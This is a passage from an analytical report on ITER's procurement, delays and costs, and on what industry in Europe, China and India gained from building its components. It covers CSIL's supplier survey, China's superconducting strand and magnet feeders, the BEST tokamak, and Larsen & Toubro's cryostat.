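Governments probably accepted so much duplication mainly because a country that only paid for ITER's magnets would have no factory that could make magnets for its own power plant. They can also defend spending more easily when the money goes to firms at home, and in the Agreement's preamble, the members promise to share benefits other than science equitably. Using several suppliers also made technical sense for the conductor. At the 2007 rate of production, the world's factories would have needed more than 30 years to make the 500 tonnes of strand the coils required.

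However, parts from many factories have to fit together. Six agencies made the conductor for the toroidal field coils, Europe and Japan wound the coils, and Japan alone made the steel cases, according to *Progress in the F4E Procurement of the EU ITER TF Coils*. A late or faulty delivery can therefore hold up work in another country. Several members also paid to develop similar tools and processes.

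The most serious quality problems came to light in November 2022, when ITER had to repair defects in sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the fuel, and in the thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat, as NucNet reported. Europe makes five of the vessel's nine sections. Starting ITER in 2025, as previously planned, would have meant running the machine with known defects, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

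In 2024 the project's leaders proposed a new schedule, which the council accepted as a working plan.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, ITER's main fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The first row overstates the delay. The plan for 2025 was a brief test at 100,000 amperes in an incomplete machine, whereas the plan for 2034 is to run at 15 million amperes with many more components installed. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports ITER's view that the two plans cannot be directly compared. The other two milestones moved by three and four years. The new plan also adds about 5 billion euros to the cost, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, a summary by the Polish fusion institute IPPLM. The 2010 estimate was about 15 billion. A single total is hard to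 calculate because most contributions are in kind.

Duplication can explain only some of the delay and added cost. In a presentation on the new plan, Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, listed late deliveries of parts such as the vacuum vessel, quality issues, problems with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and unrealistic planning. Management was also a problem. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* says an independent report in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul. A reactor with a single manufacturer for each part could still have had defective welds and a cautious regulator, though it would have had fewer suppliers to coordinate.

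The project has kept to its new schedule so far. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than expected in 2024 and 2025. Work was continuing under the same schedule when the council met in June 2026. This is encouraging, but the project had only recently relaxed that schedule.

### What European suppliers gained

Europe has the best evidence on what ITER's suppliers learned, because Fusion for Energy has to report on its performance every year. CSIL studied the agency's suppliers between 2018 and 2024 using a survey, a comparison with similar firms, an economic model and case studies.

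The survey went to 266 firms and 61 replied. Of these, 77 percent said their technical know-how had improved, 66 percent that their staff had gained new skills, and 80 percent that their reputation had benefited. Fewer reported commercial gains, with 47 percent saying their turnover had increased and 28 percent that their profits had, while 16 percent reported financial losses. These results are similar to those for CERN's suppliers, and the low response rate is a weakness here too.

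CSIL then matched suppliers with firms of the same country, industry, size and age that had no contract with the agency. Two years after signing their first contract, suppliers had about 10 percent more employees than the matched firms. Their turnover was also about 13 percent higher, but with only 48 suppliers that difference was not statistically significant. The effect on total assets was not significant either.

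Even the effect on employment is uncertain. The estimate uses 53 of the 335 firms for which CSIL had some accounts, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The number in brackets beneath it is 0.083, which CSIL calls a standard error, but a standard error that large would mean the result was not significant even at that level. The number is probably a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none. Two years is also a short time for a first contract to affect sales, since CERN's suppliers took several years to file more patents.

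Firms that innovated more under their contracts were also more likely to report losses, damage to their reputation or a risk of bankruptcy. Suppliers told CSIL that they bore too much of the risk of making something for the first time, and that the paperwork made the contracts less profitable. Some of the paperwork is unavoidable in a nuclear project, but a supplier may learn a lot from an ITER contract and still decide not to bid for another.

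CSIL and its partners used an economic model to estimate that Fusion for Energy's spending of 5.6 billion euros raised value added in the EU and Switzerland by 5.95 billion, compared with governments saving the money. The estimated gain is 3.95 billion compared with tax cuts, and only 0.37 billion, or about seven cents per euro spent, compared with a general investment programme. The last comparison is the most useful for a government choosing between ITER and other projects, but the agency's summary, *Europe's economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study*, reports only the first. The model does not establish how much firms learned, which is the stronger argument for ITER.

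SIMIC, an Italian manufacturer, is the clearest case of a firm learning from ITER work. It made prototypes of ITER components, and in 2014 it won a contract for work on ten of the toroidal-field coils. It had to buy new machines and develop its own methods of handling and welding large magnets. CSIL reports that the contracts increased its revenue and scale by about 30 percent, and that it has since worked with Italy's planned DTT tokamak and with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private American company that competes with the public fusion programmes. Ansaldo Nucleare, which makes vacuum-vessel sections, found some of its contracts commercially difficult but took them to build its skills and reputation.

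Neither case can be taken as typical. CSIL chose firms that had reported several benefits, had agreed to an interview or had been recommended by Fusion for Energy. For an earlier study, *Study on the impact of the ITER project activities in the EU*, the consultancy Trinomics chose the cases together with the European Commission and Fusion for Energy.

Korea can be sure that its own firms will make Korea's parts, but individual European countries have no such guarantee, because Fusion for Energy does not apply juste retour among them. From 2018 to 2024, French firms received about 60 percent of its contract payments, mostly because France hosts the site and more than half of the money went on buildings and power supplies. Italian firms received 20 percent and Spanish firms 13 percent. German firms received only 3.5 percent, although Germany has almost a third of the EU's industry.

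### Reactors of their own

CERN's member states largely pooled their work on the highest-energy colliders, and none is building a national rival to the LHC. ITER's members, however, kept their own fusion programmes and now plan their own next machines. Some once expected the members to take the next step together, and World Nuclear News' *Iter conductor certified for use* reported that Japan would have the right to host the demonstration reactor that followed ITER.

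Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) compares how much public money four of the members spent from 2022 to 2025. The table gives its estimates in billions of euros, excluding members' cash payments to the ITER Organization.

| Member | Other public fusion funding | In-kind contributions to ITER |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.02 | 0.43 |
| United States | 4.42 | 0.55 |
| European Union | 0.88 | 2.12 |
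| Japan | 0.61 | 0.46 |

China and the United States spent about ten times as much on other fusion work as on ITER parts, while the EU spent more than twice as much on ITER parts as on everything else in the table. The figures are rough because the European total omits much of what individual countries spend, and the Chinese total includes the registered capital of two state-backed companies, whose owners may not have paid it all in yet. Even so, the figures suggest that ITER is a small part of the Chinese and American programmes and the centre of the European one.

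China plans to reach scientific break-even, where fusion releases as much energy as the heating puts in, by about 2030 with a tokamak called BEST. It then plans to operate a larger demonstration reactor. Japan wants to show that fusion can generate electricity in the 2030s. The United States relies more on private companies, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which aims to operate its SPARC tokamak in 2027. The United Kingdom, no longer part of ITER, plans a prototype power plant for about 2040. CSIL says a European equivalent may still be ten years or more away, and warns that European firms could lose skills when their ITER work ends.

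Several of these machines should therefore start before ITER first uses deuterium and tritium in 2039. Their builders can use what members learned from making ITER's parts, but they will have to design the machines without ITER's most important experimental results.

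## China in ITER: magnets, suppliers and the reactors built at home

The institutes that make China's ITER components are also building BEST, the tokamak with which China hopes to reach break-even by about 2030. Chinese officials credit ITER with much of the country's progress in fusion. Evidence that can be dated supports this for some components, above all superconducting strand, which a Chinese firm learned to make in bulk for ITER. In other areas China already had the skill, and ITER gave it a large order to practise on. China's new domestic machines also depend on far more state money than the country has spent on ITER parts.

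### What China makes

Duan Xuru, a fusion expert at China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), told Global Times that China had taken on 18 packages of ITER components since 2008. *Magnet Support*, a page by the Chinese domestic agency ITER China, gives the number as 20.

Two state institutes lead much of the work: the Institute of Plasma Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ASIPP) in Hefei, and the Southwestern Institute of Physics (SWIP) in Chengdu, which belongs to CNNC. The shares in the table come from presentations by members of the two institutes, Fu's *Recent Progress of ITER Package in ASIPP* (2016) and Zhong's *Introduction of Fusion Research Activities at SWIP* (2026).

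| Component | China's share | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor for the toroidal-field coils | 7.5 percent | ASIPP |
| Conductor for the poloidal-field coils, the six rings that shape the plasma | 69 percent | ASIPP |
| Correction coils, which compensate for small errors in the main field | All | ASIPP |
| Magnet feeders | All | ASIPP |
| Converters that turn alternating into direct current for the magnets | 55 percent | ASIPP |
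| Magnet supports | All | SWIP |
| Electrodes for cleaning the vessel walls | All | SWIP |
| First wall, the panels that face the plasma | Part | SWIP |

SWIP finished delivering the magnet supports, which weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, in November 2023. The first wall has taken longer because the specification changed. A full-size prototype panel with a beryllium surface passed qualification in 2023, but the panels will now have a tungsten surface. SWIP signed a contract for series production in December 2025 and had to qualify the process again, which it did in June 2026. It made the prototype with Guizhou Aerospace Xinli and later signed a cooperation agreement with an institute of the state aerospace group CASIC, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *China completes core component for ITER*.

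Chinese companies also do a good deal of work outside China's in-kind contribution. In 2019 a consortium led by a CNNC subsidiary won its first contract to assemble the reactor, and Zhong lists four more between 2024 and 2026. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, has called this work the most significant part of China's growing contribution, according to Xinhua's *China contributes innovative power to global fusion development* (2025). On 26 November 2026 a CNNC-led team lowered the seventh of the nine sections of ITER's vacuum vessel into place, according to ITHome's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位* (2026), which is based on a CNNC article. SWIP and a partner have also won an order for the system to coat the vessel's walls with boron, according to China Daily's *Chinese researchers achieve technological chain integration in ITER's wall treatment* (2026). These contracts are better evidence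 of ability than the packages in the table, because Chinese companies had to win them.

### Strand and conductor

In 2008 China could make the cable for the toroidal-field coils and fit its steel jacket, but had not yet qualified its own superconducting strand.

The ITER Organization and the Chinese agency signed the procurement arrangement for this conductor on 16 June 2008, according to ITER China's *TF Conductor*. By October a test sample was on its way to SULTAN, the Swiss test facility. A Chinese company, Baosheng, had made the cable from American strand, Baoshan Iron & Steel had made the tube, and ASIPP had put them together. After 950 loadings, the sample still carried its full current without resistance at 6.9 kelvin, one of the best results SULTAN had recorded for this type of conductor. ITER attributes ASIPP's method to the institute's construction of EAST, a superconducting tokamak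 in Hefei that produced its first plasma in September 2006, two months before the members signed the ITER Agreement. ASIPP could not have learned much from a four-month-old contract, although it did have ITER's design to work from.

China started further behind in superconducting strand. Western Superconducting Technologies, a company in Xi'an, passed ITER's certification in 2010. It then made all the strand for China's share, 35 tonnes of niobium-tin and 174 tonnes of niobium-titanium, according to *Completion of Superconducting Strand Manufacturing for ITER*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The last niobium-tin left the factory in September 2015. Niobium-tin output averaged about seven tonnes a year over roughly five years, nearly half of world production in 2007. The company had no certified strand when China made its first sample, so its output is the strongest evidence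 that an ITER order created a capability in China.

Niobium-titanium, the less demanding and more common of the two alloys, makes up 83 percent of the weight. Hospital scanners and the LHC's main magnets also use it. Most of it went into the conductor for the poloidal-field coils, of which China agreed in October 2008 to make 45.4 kilometres (Griffith, 2008, *China signs first Procurement Arrangement for poloidal field conductors*).

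ASIPP turned a workshop technique into series production. It set up a quality management system and built three assembly lines, one of which can make conductor up to a kilometre long. In October 2011 it finished its first full-length piece, a 760-metre dummy conductor containing no superconductor. Representatives of the Chinese agency and the ITER Organization attended each stage, from welding the tube to the final test. ASIPP sent 100 metres to Europe and the rest to Japan for winding practice. Wu Yu of ASIPP also reports in *760-metre dummy conductor fabricated at ASIPP* (Wu, 2011) that all three of China's short samples had passed their tests at SULTAN.

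None of these accounts mentions a failed test. The Chinese conductor may never have failed one, but the writers all worked for the project or one of its suppliers and were marking milestones, so they may have left failures out. China finished its share of the toroidal-field conductor in December 2015, seven years after signing the agreement. ITER's *China completes toroidal field conductors* (2016) reports a speech from that time by Arnaud Devred, who headed ITER's superconductor section. He said he had wanted to bring every supplier of strand, cable and conductor to the same standard of quality control. China plausibly gained this quality control, since a factory that has to document every weld for a foreign inspector over several years develops habits it can use for any later magnet.

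The ministry also says that China now makes all its low-temperature superconducting strand at home and has world-class capacity. Both claims are self-reported by the body that oversees China's part in ITER. The tonnages are easier to trust, because ITER's staff had to accept the strand before China got credit for it.

### The magnet feeders

ITER's 31 feeders carry electric current, liquid helium and instrument cables to the magnets through the wall of the cryostat, the vacuum tank that surrounds the reactor. Each feeder is 30 to 40 metres long and weighs about 50 tonnes. The most delicate part is the current lead, which has to carry up to 68,000 amperes from equipment at room temperature to a magnet at −269°C. To let in as little heat as possible, the lead uses a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than niobium-tin.

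ASIPP began making trial parts in mid-2010, before there was a contract. The ITER Organization and the Chinese agency signed the procurement arrangement on 26 January 2011. When *Magnet feeders* (Mitchell 2011) described a visit to Hefei in February 2011, the agency was still preparing its call for tenders, but ASIPP had already made several kinds of part and was building new workshops. A domestic agency that wants a national institute to learn can give it such a head start, but CERN's purchasing rules would make that difficult.

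The feeder design was not finished either. *Way forward paved for ITER's feeder system* (Griffith, 2011) identified high-voltage insulation as the hardest open problem. Neil Mitchell, the head of ITER's magnet division, said the arrangement had been difficult because the feeders connect to so many other systems, rather than because the technology was especially advanced. That suggests ASIPP had more to learn about coordinating and documenting a large engineering job than about superconductors.

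Qualification took almost five years. ASIPP tested the junction boxes in 2014, and in 2015 it ran fatigue, cold and thermal-shock tests on one of the units that pass through the cryostat wall. It also had to build a facility to test the current leads. The first pair, for 10,000 amperes, passed after two weeks of testing in early 2015. The ITER Organization had supplied the complete control system, including the part that detects when a superconductor is starting to fail (Bauer, *Successful test of current lead prototypes in China*, 2015). In November 2015 a panel that included European and outside experts cleared the first unit for manufacture (ITER, *First magnet feeder component cleared for manufacturing*, 2015). ASIPP delivered that unit in 2017, and ITER China's *Feeder & CL* describes it as the first component of ITER's magnet system to reach the site.

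In April 2025 ASIPP handed over the last of the very large feeder components. By then it had delivered more than 100 major components and completed 85 percent of the package. The domestic share of key components had risen from 31 to 100 percent, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Final Correction Coil In-Cryostat Feeder for ITER Project Completed and Handover Achieved* (2025).

This is the most precise official figure for what China learned from ITER, but it is hard to interpret. The academy, ASIPP's parent body, does not define a key component or give a date for the 31 percent. It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to the number of parts, their weight or their cost, and no outside body seems to have checked it. If the figure is right, Chinese suppliers replaced about two-thirds of what ASIPP once had to buy abroad, which is a gain in national capacity. It is still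 weak evidence of design ability, because ASIPP built the feeders to a design it had developed jointly with the ITER Organization.

### A European coil made in Hefei

Europe placed the sixth poloidal-field coil, PF6, with ASIPP, as Fusion for Energy and the ITER Organization both confirm. China, which joined ITER long after Europe had helped to design it, was supplying one of the project's founders. ITER China says PF6 is the only package that Europe placed overseas.

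Europe had PF6 made away from the ITER site partly because it was the only one of Europe's five coils that could travel by sea and road. It was the smallest of the five, at 10 metres across and 400 tonnes. Europe made the other four in a workshop at the site, and having PF6 made elsewhere let it work on two coils at once.

Fusion for Energy's *First of the six ITER Poloidal Field coils manufactured* describes how the partners divided the work. Russia and Europe made the conductor in 18 lengths of 720 metres each. ASIPP wound it into flat coils, stacked them, connected them with 17 superconducting joints and soaked the whole in epoxy resin under vacuum. Applying the resin was among the hardest steps on such a large coil, and a single bad joint could have damaged the magnet. European engineers took turns supervising the work in Hefei. Fusion for Energy lists exchanging technical know-how as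 one purpose of the partnership.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Agreement signed | May 2013 (ITER) or October 2013 (ITER China) |
| ASIPP qualifies the key components | End of 2016 |
| First full-size winding | January 2017 |
| Original delivery date | Around the end of 2018 |
| Coil complete | September 2019 |
| Coil reaches France | June 2020 |

The coil was therefore about a year and a half late, although Fusion for Energy still counted it as on time in 2019, when ITER's assembly schedule could accommodate the delay. Qualification took as long as manufacture. According to ITER China's *PF6*, ASIPP ran up to 100 preparatory experiments, and most of the 70 or so staff had already worked on EAST or on ITER's correction coils.

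In ITER's *A celebration for the first ring coil*, Jean-Marc Filhol, then in charge of Fusion for Energy's ITER programme, said that ASIPP had gained further experience in making large superconducting coils for tokamaks. His comment carries more weight than similar Chinese statements, since a European official has little reason to exaggerate what a foreign competitor learned at Europe's expense. The word "further" also implies that ASIPP already had some experience.

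PF6 resembles the jointly developed CERN orders from which suppliers learned most. In 2021 it became the first of the ring magnets to go into the reactor pit. The consortium led by the CNNC subsidiary installed it, according to World Nuclear News' *Assembly of ITER magnet system starts*.

### EAST, HL-3 and BEST

China has two state fusion programmes, and both began decades before ITER. SWIP dates from 1965 and has built more than 20 experimental devices, including the tokamaks HL-1 in 1984 and HL-2A in 2002. Its largest is HL-3, which produced its first plasma in December 2020. In 2025 SWIP measured the temperature of HL-3's atomic nuclei at 117 million degrees. HL-3 and ITER benefit each other. SWIP opened HL-3 to ITER's researchers in 2023, and more than 80 scientists from ITER and from abroad have since taken part in its experiments. Zhong says HL-3's next main task is experiments with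 deuterium and tritium.

ASIPP's EAST tokamak has superconducting magnets, so it can hold a plasma for much longer than a machine with copper coils. In January 2025 it kept one at 100 million degrees for 1,066 seconds, a record according to Chinese state television. EAST is too small to produce much fusion energy, and ASIPP's next machine, BEST, is meant to produce more.

Construction of BEST in Hefei began in 2023. The Star's *Clean limitless energy exists* (2025) reports that Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER, saw little more than an empty platform when he visited in January 2024. On 1 October 2026 Chinese state television reported that the buildings were in use and the assembly of the machine was more than half complete. Workers had started on the central task of fitting the vacuum vessel, thermal shield and toroidal-field magnets inside one another, according to Global Times' *China's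 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*. Eastmoney's *“人造太阳”建设，迎新进展* (2026) reports that Shanghai Electric said in November it had shipped the fourth set of vessel components.

The plan is to finish assembling BEST by the end of 2027, produce a first plasma soon afterwards and run on deuterium and tritium by the end of 2030. Centrum.cz's *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny*, a Czech report that draws on the published research plan, describes the schedule as tight because it allows for no serious complications. In the plan's cautious scenario, the plasma releases about 1.5 times the energy put in to heat it and produces more than 50 megawatts of fusion power. The Hefei Institutes of Physical Science, ASIPP's parent organisation, gives a range of 20 to 200 megawatts.

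Global Times repeats a Xinhua forecast that BEST will be the first machine to demonstrate electricity from fusion. That could be true for a small amount of power, but BEST will not be a power plant, because the ratio of 1.5 leaves out the power used by the magnets, cooling and pumps. Even so, if BEST reaches that ratio in 2030, it will do so nine years before ITER is due to use the same fuel.

ASIPP and EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, wrote BEST's research plan together. The Star's *Europe’s top nuclear minds are betting on China* (2025) attributes part of European physicists' interest to ITER's delays. Some researchers who might have expected to run experiments in France in the late 2020s may now run them in Hefei.

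### China Fusion Energy and the next machines

In July 2025 CNNC launched China Fusion Energy Co. in Shanghai with registered capital of 15 billion yuan (about 2.1 billion dollars). About 11.5 billion yuan of this was new investment, according to Caixin Global's *China launches national fusion energy firm* (2025). CNNC holds 50.35 percent, according to Tian's *State-backed fusion energy firm debuts in Shanghai with 15b yuan investment*. The other shareholders include the state oil company CNPC, a national green development fund and investors from Shanghai, Zhejiang and Chengdu. Caixin Global describes a three-stage plan that starts with experimental reactors, and says commercial fusion in China is acknowledged to be decades away.

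SWIP, which has more than 2,000 employees and makes ITER's first wall and magnet supports, is now affiliated with the new company and provides its technical base. The company plans to build HL-4 in Shanghai, a tokamak with stronger magnets made from high-temperature superconductor. SWIP has already completed a production line for that type of conductor.

China's plans for a larger reactor long centred on the China Fusion Engineering Test Reactor (CFETR), and ASIPP's new research centre, CRAFT, is meant to solve the problems of building it. Officials launched the centre in September 2019, at the ceremony for the finished PF6 coil. ChinaTalk's *All In On Fusion* puts its cost at 570 million dollars for 20 facilities. According to Nuclear Engineering International, robots developed at CRAFT now place BEST's components to within millimetres. The plans for CFETR have since changed, and Shanghai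 Electric now says a demonstration reactor called CFEDR will follow BEST.

### Who and what carried over

Some people have led work on both ITER and the new machines. Song Yuntao met ITER's engineers to discuss the feeders in 2011, and ASIPP's 2016 organisation chart shows him in charge of that package. He represented ASIPP at the PF6 ceremony and is now the institute's director and one of the main spokesmen for BEST. Wu Yu ran the conductor package. Qin Jinggang, who was responsible for ITER's superconducting cables, said in China Daily's *China participates in global cooperation for unlimited, clean fusion energy* that the project had improved China's manufacturing, research and management.

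*China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026) reports that two new magnets passed their tests in mid-2026. One is a high-temperature superconducting coil for the centre of BEST. The other is a D-shaped toroidal-field coil that weighs 582 tonnes and, according to ASIPP, stores three times as much energy as its equivalent in ITER. Sixteen of these coils will form a ring weighing about 9,300 tonnes. The whole of BEST weighs 6,000 tonnes, so the coil must be for a later reactor.

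The basic design of ITER's conductor, a cable inside a steel jacket, was also used in a new conductor that ASIPP and foreign partners tested in 2025 at SULTAN, in Switzerland. The new conductor carried 80,000 amperes and is meant for reactors with stronger magnetic fields than ITER's. It uses tapes of high-temperature superconductor in place of niobium-tin strand. Frontiers Journals' *First 80-kA HTS CICC for High-Field Fusion Reactor Applications Successfully Tested* (2025) lists Song, Wu and Qin among the researchers, along with Devred, who had set ITER's standards for conductor. Song has described the 2026 magnets as a product of self-reliance along the whole chain, from raw materials to finished coil. That may be true of the manufacturing, but the conductor research still relied on SULTAN and European colleagues.

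The commercial suppliers are harder to trace. The clearest public links between ITER and the new machines are ASIPP and SWIP, both state institutes. Knowing whether BEST's magnets use Western Superconducting's strand, and whether the companies that made feeder parts now supply BEST, would be a much better guide than any official statement to how far the ability has spread into Chinese industry.

### How much ITER explains

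Duan told Global Times that taking part in ITER had greatly raised the level of Chinese fusion research, and that China had caught up with other countries and overtaken them in some areas. His evidence is mostly a list of packages. Accounts from outsiders who agree with him are more useful. Pitts told The Star that China had learned a great deal from ITER and was now applying it. Beemsterboer, who worked with the Chinese manufacturers on the magnet supports, said that a few years earlier it might have been unbelievable for China to make them, according to CGTN's *China delivers first batch of crucial parts to int'l fusion power project*. Both speak from direct experience, but neither says what China would have done without ITER.

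The new facilities are better evidence of ITER's effect, because they were physically built and can be dated. Fu told a conference in 2016 that ASIPP had used the domestic agency's money to do much research and build many test facilities to complete its packages. These included a 3,200-square-metre workshop with a clean room for the feeders, and a hall that can test power equipment at up to 500,000 amperes of direct current. ASIPP would have had little reason to build either on this scale for EAST alone. ITER also gave it access to other members' expertise. Between 2011 and 2014, for example, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in the United States led the design analysis for a set of coils inside ITER's vessel, and ASIPP made the prototypes.

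Several facts count against ITER as the main cause of China's fusion capacity. China had built EAST, a superconducting tokamak, before it signed the ITER Agreement, and ASIPP's first ITER conductor passed its test within months. ITER cannot have taught China to run high-temperature plasmas, because ITER has never produced one. China also learned from others. Asia Times mentions French companies and students sent to the United States, and several physicists who returned from abroad had trained at CERN or in American laboratories.

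| Ability | Before ITER's orders | Added for ITER | Later use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making cable and fitting its jacket | Methods from EAST | Three production lines, quality system | 80,000-ampere conductor |
| Niobium-tin strand | First sample used American strand | 35 tonnes of Chinese strand | Unclear |
| Magnet feeders | 31 percent of key components domestic, at an unknown date | All domestic, by the academy's account | Unclear |
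| Winding large coils | EAST's magnets | Correction coils, PF6 | 582-tonne coil |
| Running plasmas | Tokamaks since the 1980s | Very little, as ITER has not started | HL-3, EAST and BEST |

China's fusion spending is the other rival explanation. World Economic Forum (2026), citing press reports, puts it at about 1.5 billion dollars a year, almost double what the US government allocated to fusion research in 2024. Fusion for Energy's figures put China only 14 percent ahead, so the comparison depends heavily on what is counted. On either estimate, the parts China makes for ITER are a small share of its fusion spending. With that budget and EAST's engineers, China could probably have built something like BEST without ITER, but it would have had to pay for the production lines and the practice on large coils itself, and would perhaps have started later.

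Joining ITER may have encouraged China to spend more on fusion at home. When China was deciding whether to join, at a price of 5 billion yuan, some academicians wrote to the country's leaders to object. They doubted that China had the absorptive capacity to benefit, asking what schoolchildren could learn by going to college. Caixin Global's *Experimental international reactor powers China's dreams of limitless energy* (2020) reports that Huo, a leading advocate of joining, pressed the government to spend as much on domestic fusion research as it gave to ITER. If membership helped him win that argument, it contributed to the domestic programme as well as to China's work on ITER parts. ITER's delays may also have encouraged domestic spending, since a country that wanted to study a burning plasma before the late 2030s had to build its own machine. Neither effect is easy to measure.

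Korea is the best available comparison, because it owes the same share of ITER's cost as China and has also built its own superconducting tokamak. That machine, KSTAR, has niobium-tin magnets and produced its first plasma in 2008. Korean industry makes conductor for ITER, as well as the 45 percent of the AC/DC converters that China does not make. Yet Korea does not appear to be building a machine comparable to BEST, which suggests that ITER membership alone did not produce BEST. The difference probably lies in how much each government chose to spend at home, although China's economy is also about ten times the size of Korea's and its companies have won many more contracts at the ITER site.

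## India in ITER: the cryostat, the companies and the fusion programme at home

India owes the same share of ITER's cost as China and Korea. Its companies made ITER's largest component, the cryostat, and have since won contracts directly from the ITER Organization. They already had most of the necessary skills, some of them from India's fission programme. The skills they gained through ITER have so far been useful mainly there, because the Indian government has not funded a new tokamak, whereas China is building BEST.

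### India's share of the work

The Indian cabinet approved membership of ITER in July 2007, at an expected cost of 25 billion rupees. Oneindia's *India to participate in Rs 2,500 cr thermonuclear reactor* (2007) quotes a minister saying that the project would let India "leapfrog" in fusion technology. ITER counts 14 Indian packages, while India Science and Technology's *Mega Science Projects & Facilities*, a government page, lists nine, probably because it groups them differently. The packages include the cryostat, shielding for the vacuum vessel, cooling-water and cryogenic systems, and a beam of fast atoms for measuring the plasma.

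India's Department of Atomic Energy told parliament that Indian companies would make or help make most of the country's ITER parts, whereas China gave much of its work to two state fusion institutes. The cryostat went to Larsen & Toubro (L&T), a Mumbai conglomerate that builds power stations, ships and submarines.

### Building the cryostat

The cryostat, the vacuum tank around the reactor, keeps heat away from the cold magnets and carries the weight of the machine. According to ITER (2012), it is 29.4 metres across and 29 metres high, weighs about 3,850 tonnes and is made of steel 50 to 250 millimetres thick. It has more than 200 openings, some four metres wide, for pipes, magnet feeders and other equipment.

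The ITER Organization designed the cryostat with ITER-India, India's domestic agency, which signed the manufacturing contract with L&T on 17 August 2012. L&T could therefore learn a lot about making such a vessel but less about designing one.

The cryostat was too large to ship whole, so L&T made it in 54 segments at Hazira, on India's north-western coast. The company sent the segments to France and joined them into four large sections in a workshop on the ITER site. The last step is to lower the sections into the reactor pit and weld them together.

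L&T was making full-scale mock-ups of parts by December 2013 and began producing the cryostat segments in late 2015. The base went into the pit in May 2020, and manufacture at Hazira ended that June, according to ITER's *Cryostat manufacturing comes to an end in India*. In March 2022 L&T finished the lid, the last of the four sections, and said it had completed its work in the site workshop ahead of schedule. Its announcement, *L&T completes Top Lid Assembly of Cryostat for Global Fusion Project* (2022), gave 2025 as the date for fitting the lid, but ITER has since replaced that schedule.

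### What L&T already knew

M.V. Kotwal, then head of L&T's heavy engineering division, told Arnoux (2013) in *Indian giant faces the challenges of a "unique object"* that his staff had mastered about 6,000 welding techniques and would have to develop "a couple more" for the cryostat. L&T already had much relevant experience. Its Hazira complex made offshore oil platforms, submarines and giant boilers, and its forge could produce more than 40,000 tonnes of finished forgings a year, according to ITER's *In the cradle of the cryostat*.

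Kotwal was more concerned about organisation. L&T was not used to starting mock-ups while parts of the design were still changing, and it needed to know early how the cryostat would fit the other manufacturers' parts. L&T had worked to American nuclear safety codes but never to French ones, so it had to develop new methods of measurement and ultrasonic inspection. It also had to run a large job in Europe, with a conference call between Hazira and the site every working day. L&T subcontracted welding in France to a German company, MAN Energy Solutions, so some of the experience gained there went to Germany.

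L&T had faced some of the difficulties before. The pieces were so large that it had to bring the machine tools to them, as it had done for India's fast breeder reactor, a fission reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The breeder programme had prepared L&T for the cryostat much as the EAST tokamak had prepared China's engineers for ITER's conductor.

Rohit Vijay, of the Indian think tank CSEP, credits ITER with teaching Indian industry to build large vacuum vessels, cryogenic systems, neutron shielding and power systems to fusion specifications, according to Business Standard's *India brings nuclear fusion into energy planning as deployment talks begin* (2026). L&T could already build very large steel vessels, so for the cryostat the gain he describes would mainly be in meeting fusion specifications.

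### Fifty thousand plates

India also supplied steel shielding blocks for ITER's vacuum vessel, which required a different skill. The blocks fill 55 percent of the space between the vessel's double walls and stop neutrons from reaching the magnets and other equipment outside. They consist of 50,500 plates of many sizes and shapes. Avasarala Technologies and L&T made the plates, and L&T assembled up to 11 of them into each block in a temperature-controlled workshop. L&T then shipped blocks to Korea, where engineers fitted them into the vessel sections that Korea was making.

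L&T had to keep a few enormous pieces of the cryostat accurate through forging, welding and shipping. For the shielding, the companies had to make thousands of small parts correctly and track each one, because Korea's sections could not be finished without them. This work is closer to series production, and its methods could be useful in many industries. It is harder to say what Avasarala learned, because there seems to be no published account of what it could do beforehand.

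In June 2021 Bernard Bigot, then ITER's Director-General, said in an interview published by Glamsham that India had finished making the shielding blocks and had delivered all the parts for the secondary cooling-water system. He said its delivery and installation of the cryogenic pipework was about 95 percent complete.

### Contracts won directly from ITER

L&T has won several contracts from the ITER Organization that were not part of India's in-kind contribution. In October 2016 it won an order with the French company CNIM for port plugs, the structures that hold measuring instruments in the vessel's openings (Udintsev, 2016, *Indian and French companies will manufacture port plug structures*). In 2024 it won the contract to align the vessel's ports and weld them in the pit. L&T did not publish the price, but according to Anand it put the contract in a class that covers orders of 10 to 25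 billion rupees, or roughly 120 to 300 million dollars.

In April 2025 L&T also won an order for long-reach robots that will install the blanket that lines the vessel, according to *Machine Assembly IVC* (2025). The company lists extensions for the vessel's inspection ports as another current job. INOX India, which supplied ITER through the Indian agency, now has its own contract to refurbish thermal shields, according to ITER's *Two days, two high-level visits* (2026).

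These contracts are the best evidence that ITER work made Indian firms more competitive. Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General, cited L&T's reliability on earlier ITER work when ITER and L&T signed an agreement to cooperate on assembly technology, according to ITER's *Images of the Week*. Port welding is also similar to L&T's work on the cryostat. The port-plug order is weaker evidence because L&T had only just begun assembling the cryostat in France when it won the order. So are the robots, which are a different kind of product.

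On the public evidence, ITER has made L&T a better supplier to ITER, but evidence that L&T has reused its new methods outside fusion is much harder to find. When L&T announced that the lid was complete, it named refineries, fertiliser plants and nuclear power stations among its other customers, but no product that it had made for them with methods from the cryostat. It may use its new inspection methods every day without mentioning them, because companies seldom publish such details.

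### Small tokamaks and an unfunded successor

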